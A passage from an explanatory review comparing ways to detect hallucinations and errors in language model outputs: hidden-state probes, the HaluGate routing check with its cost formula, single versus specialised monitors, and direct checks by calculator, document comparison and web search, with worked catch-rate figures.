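| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Comparison with a text | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

No detector did best everywhere. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *OpenHalDet*, using 16 detectors and 17 datasets that also cover code and tool use.

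On GSM8K, combining keyword removal with agreement between samples raised AUROC from 0.78 for the better single detector to 0.82. The same combination gave no gain on ScientistQA. Adding a hidden-state probe to keyword removal on GSM8K improved on the better detector by only 0.004–0.014.

Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by whether the model lacked the knowledge, had learned something false, was distracted by the context or gave unstable answers. They used these labels to explain the results, and they state that the labels are not meant for routing. Assigning a label requires the right answer, which a monitor in use doesn't have.

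One system in practical use routes by the type of request. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that sits between users and a set of language models and includes a hallucination check called HaluGate. A small classifier first decides whether a request calls for fact-checking. If it does, a second model marks passages in the answer that the available documents or tool results don't support, and a third labels each passage as supported, contradicted or neither. The expected cost is

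cost = C(gate) + p × (C(detector) + k × C(explainer))

where p is the share of requests that need checking and k is the average number of marked passages. In practice, 40–60% of requests skip the check, which saves roughly that share of the cost of the last two models. The gate is only as safe as its categories, though. HaluGate treats code generation as a task that usually needs no factual check, so an error in code could pass without any detector examining it.

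### The case for one monitor

Nobody can label every type of error, so a monitor also has to work on types missing from its training data. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested this on tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to run other software. They trained linear probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing parameters, and tested them on others, such as invented tools and wrong data types. They then swapped the two groups. For many models AUROC was above 0.75 both ways, and the probes did better than a measure of the model's confidence.

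Transfer was 0.05–0.10 better in models with 70 billion weights than in those with about 8 billion. This suggests that a single monitor may become more practical as models grow, although the models also differed in training. All the errors occurred in one narrow task, so the test provides little evidence about transfer from a wrong tool call to a misremembered date.

False alarms remained a problem even when the probes were trained on every type of error. When set to catch 90% of errors, they also flagged about 34% of correct calls in the 70-billion-weight models and 50–60% in the smaller ones. A team that can review only a limited number of alarms might therefore prefer one good general probe at a strict threshold rather than adding more probes.

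*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports transfer between less similar tasks. A detector trained on reasoning benchmarks also picked true statements over slightly altered false ones and checked claims against evidence. On these factual tests, it beat two other trained detectors by 11–16 percentage points on two Qwen models.

But the main results average over the three training sets that transferred best, and two of those consist of school science questions, which require factual knowledge as well as reasoning. The factual tests also used supplied statements rather than the model's own mistakes. The results are encouraging for a single monitor, but they don't show that a detector trained only on faulty reasoning catches recall errors.

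Bhandari and colleagues offer some hope that the simplest design, a probe trained on one kind of data, could work. Their networks, trained on trivia, beat conventional probes in five of six tests on other datasets, but all six tests involved only recall.

A single monitor is also easier to maintain. When the model changes, it needs one threshold and one set of tests, whereas three probes and a router each need their own checks. A mistake in the router can also keep a good probe from being used. The single monitor's advantage is smaller if the three probes share a data pipeline.

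### Checking the answer directly

A probe estimates the chance of an error from indirect evidence. Sometimes a program or another model can test the answer itself.

Arithmetic is the clearest case where an external tool works better than a probe. The probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* were about 85% accurate at detecting errors in the sums inside word problems. A calculator that reads the written equation can check a sum such as 18 + 23 + 27 + 34 without error. It takes almost no compute and, unlike a probe, also gives the correct result.

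A calculator can check the arithmetic in an equation, but not whether the equation was the right one to write. A program could catch a miscopied figure by checking that each number in the equation appears in the company report. If the model multiplies where it should add, both checks may pass. A probe or a second model that follows the reasoning is more useful for catching that kind of error.

A model that reads the document is a strong alternative to a probe for detecting context-unfaithful errors. In Parchiev and colleagues' tests, a trained judge of this kind beat the probes. On ScientistQA, comparing the answer with full profiles of the scientists gave an AUROC of 0.987, while hidden-state detectors scored 0.57–0.66. The gap shows how much having the right document can help, though Hu and colleagues warn that this isn't a like-for-like test, because the hidden-state detectors didn't have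 the profiles.

The method depends on the quality of the evidence and of the checker that reads it. The same type of comparison performed close to chance on GSM8K and DROP, where the answer often has to be calculated. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, a general-purpose checker, MiniCheck, scored 0.66, well below their probes. The gain from averaging shows that a probe can also be useful alongside a good text detector.

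Detecting recall errors requires a lookup, since the right answer is not in the prompt and cannot be calculated. *HalluHard* (2026) grades models this way, using a language model that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for each one. It searches again if the evidence is insufficient, then checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim.

Checking claims against the web can catch a falsehood that the model learned in training and states confidently, even though its hidden states may contain no sign of the error. But it is slow, and it fails if the web has no reliable source or repeats the mistake. Li, Fang and colleagues found that gathering evidence often accounts for most of the cost of detection.

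A probe can reduce the number of searches by selecting which answers to look up. In the example, the general monitor at a 5% false-alarm rate would send 830 of 10,000 answers to a search, including 360 of the 600 errors. The searches would clear many of the 470 false alarms, but they would not catch the 240 errors the probe missed.

Direct checks can also run alongside a general probe. Suppose a calculator catches 90% of the 200 reasoning errors and raises no false alarms. If the probe and the calculator miss errors independently, together they catch 432 errors instead of 360, still with 470 false alarms. The 90% is invented and would be too high for problems where the model chooses the wrong operation. But a calculator that caught only half the reasoning errors would still raise the total to 400, slightly more than the three specialised probes catch with the same number of false alarms.
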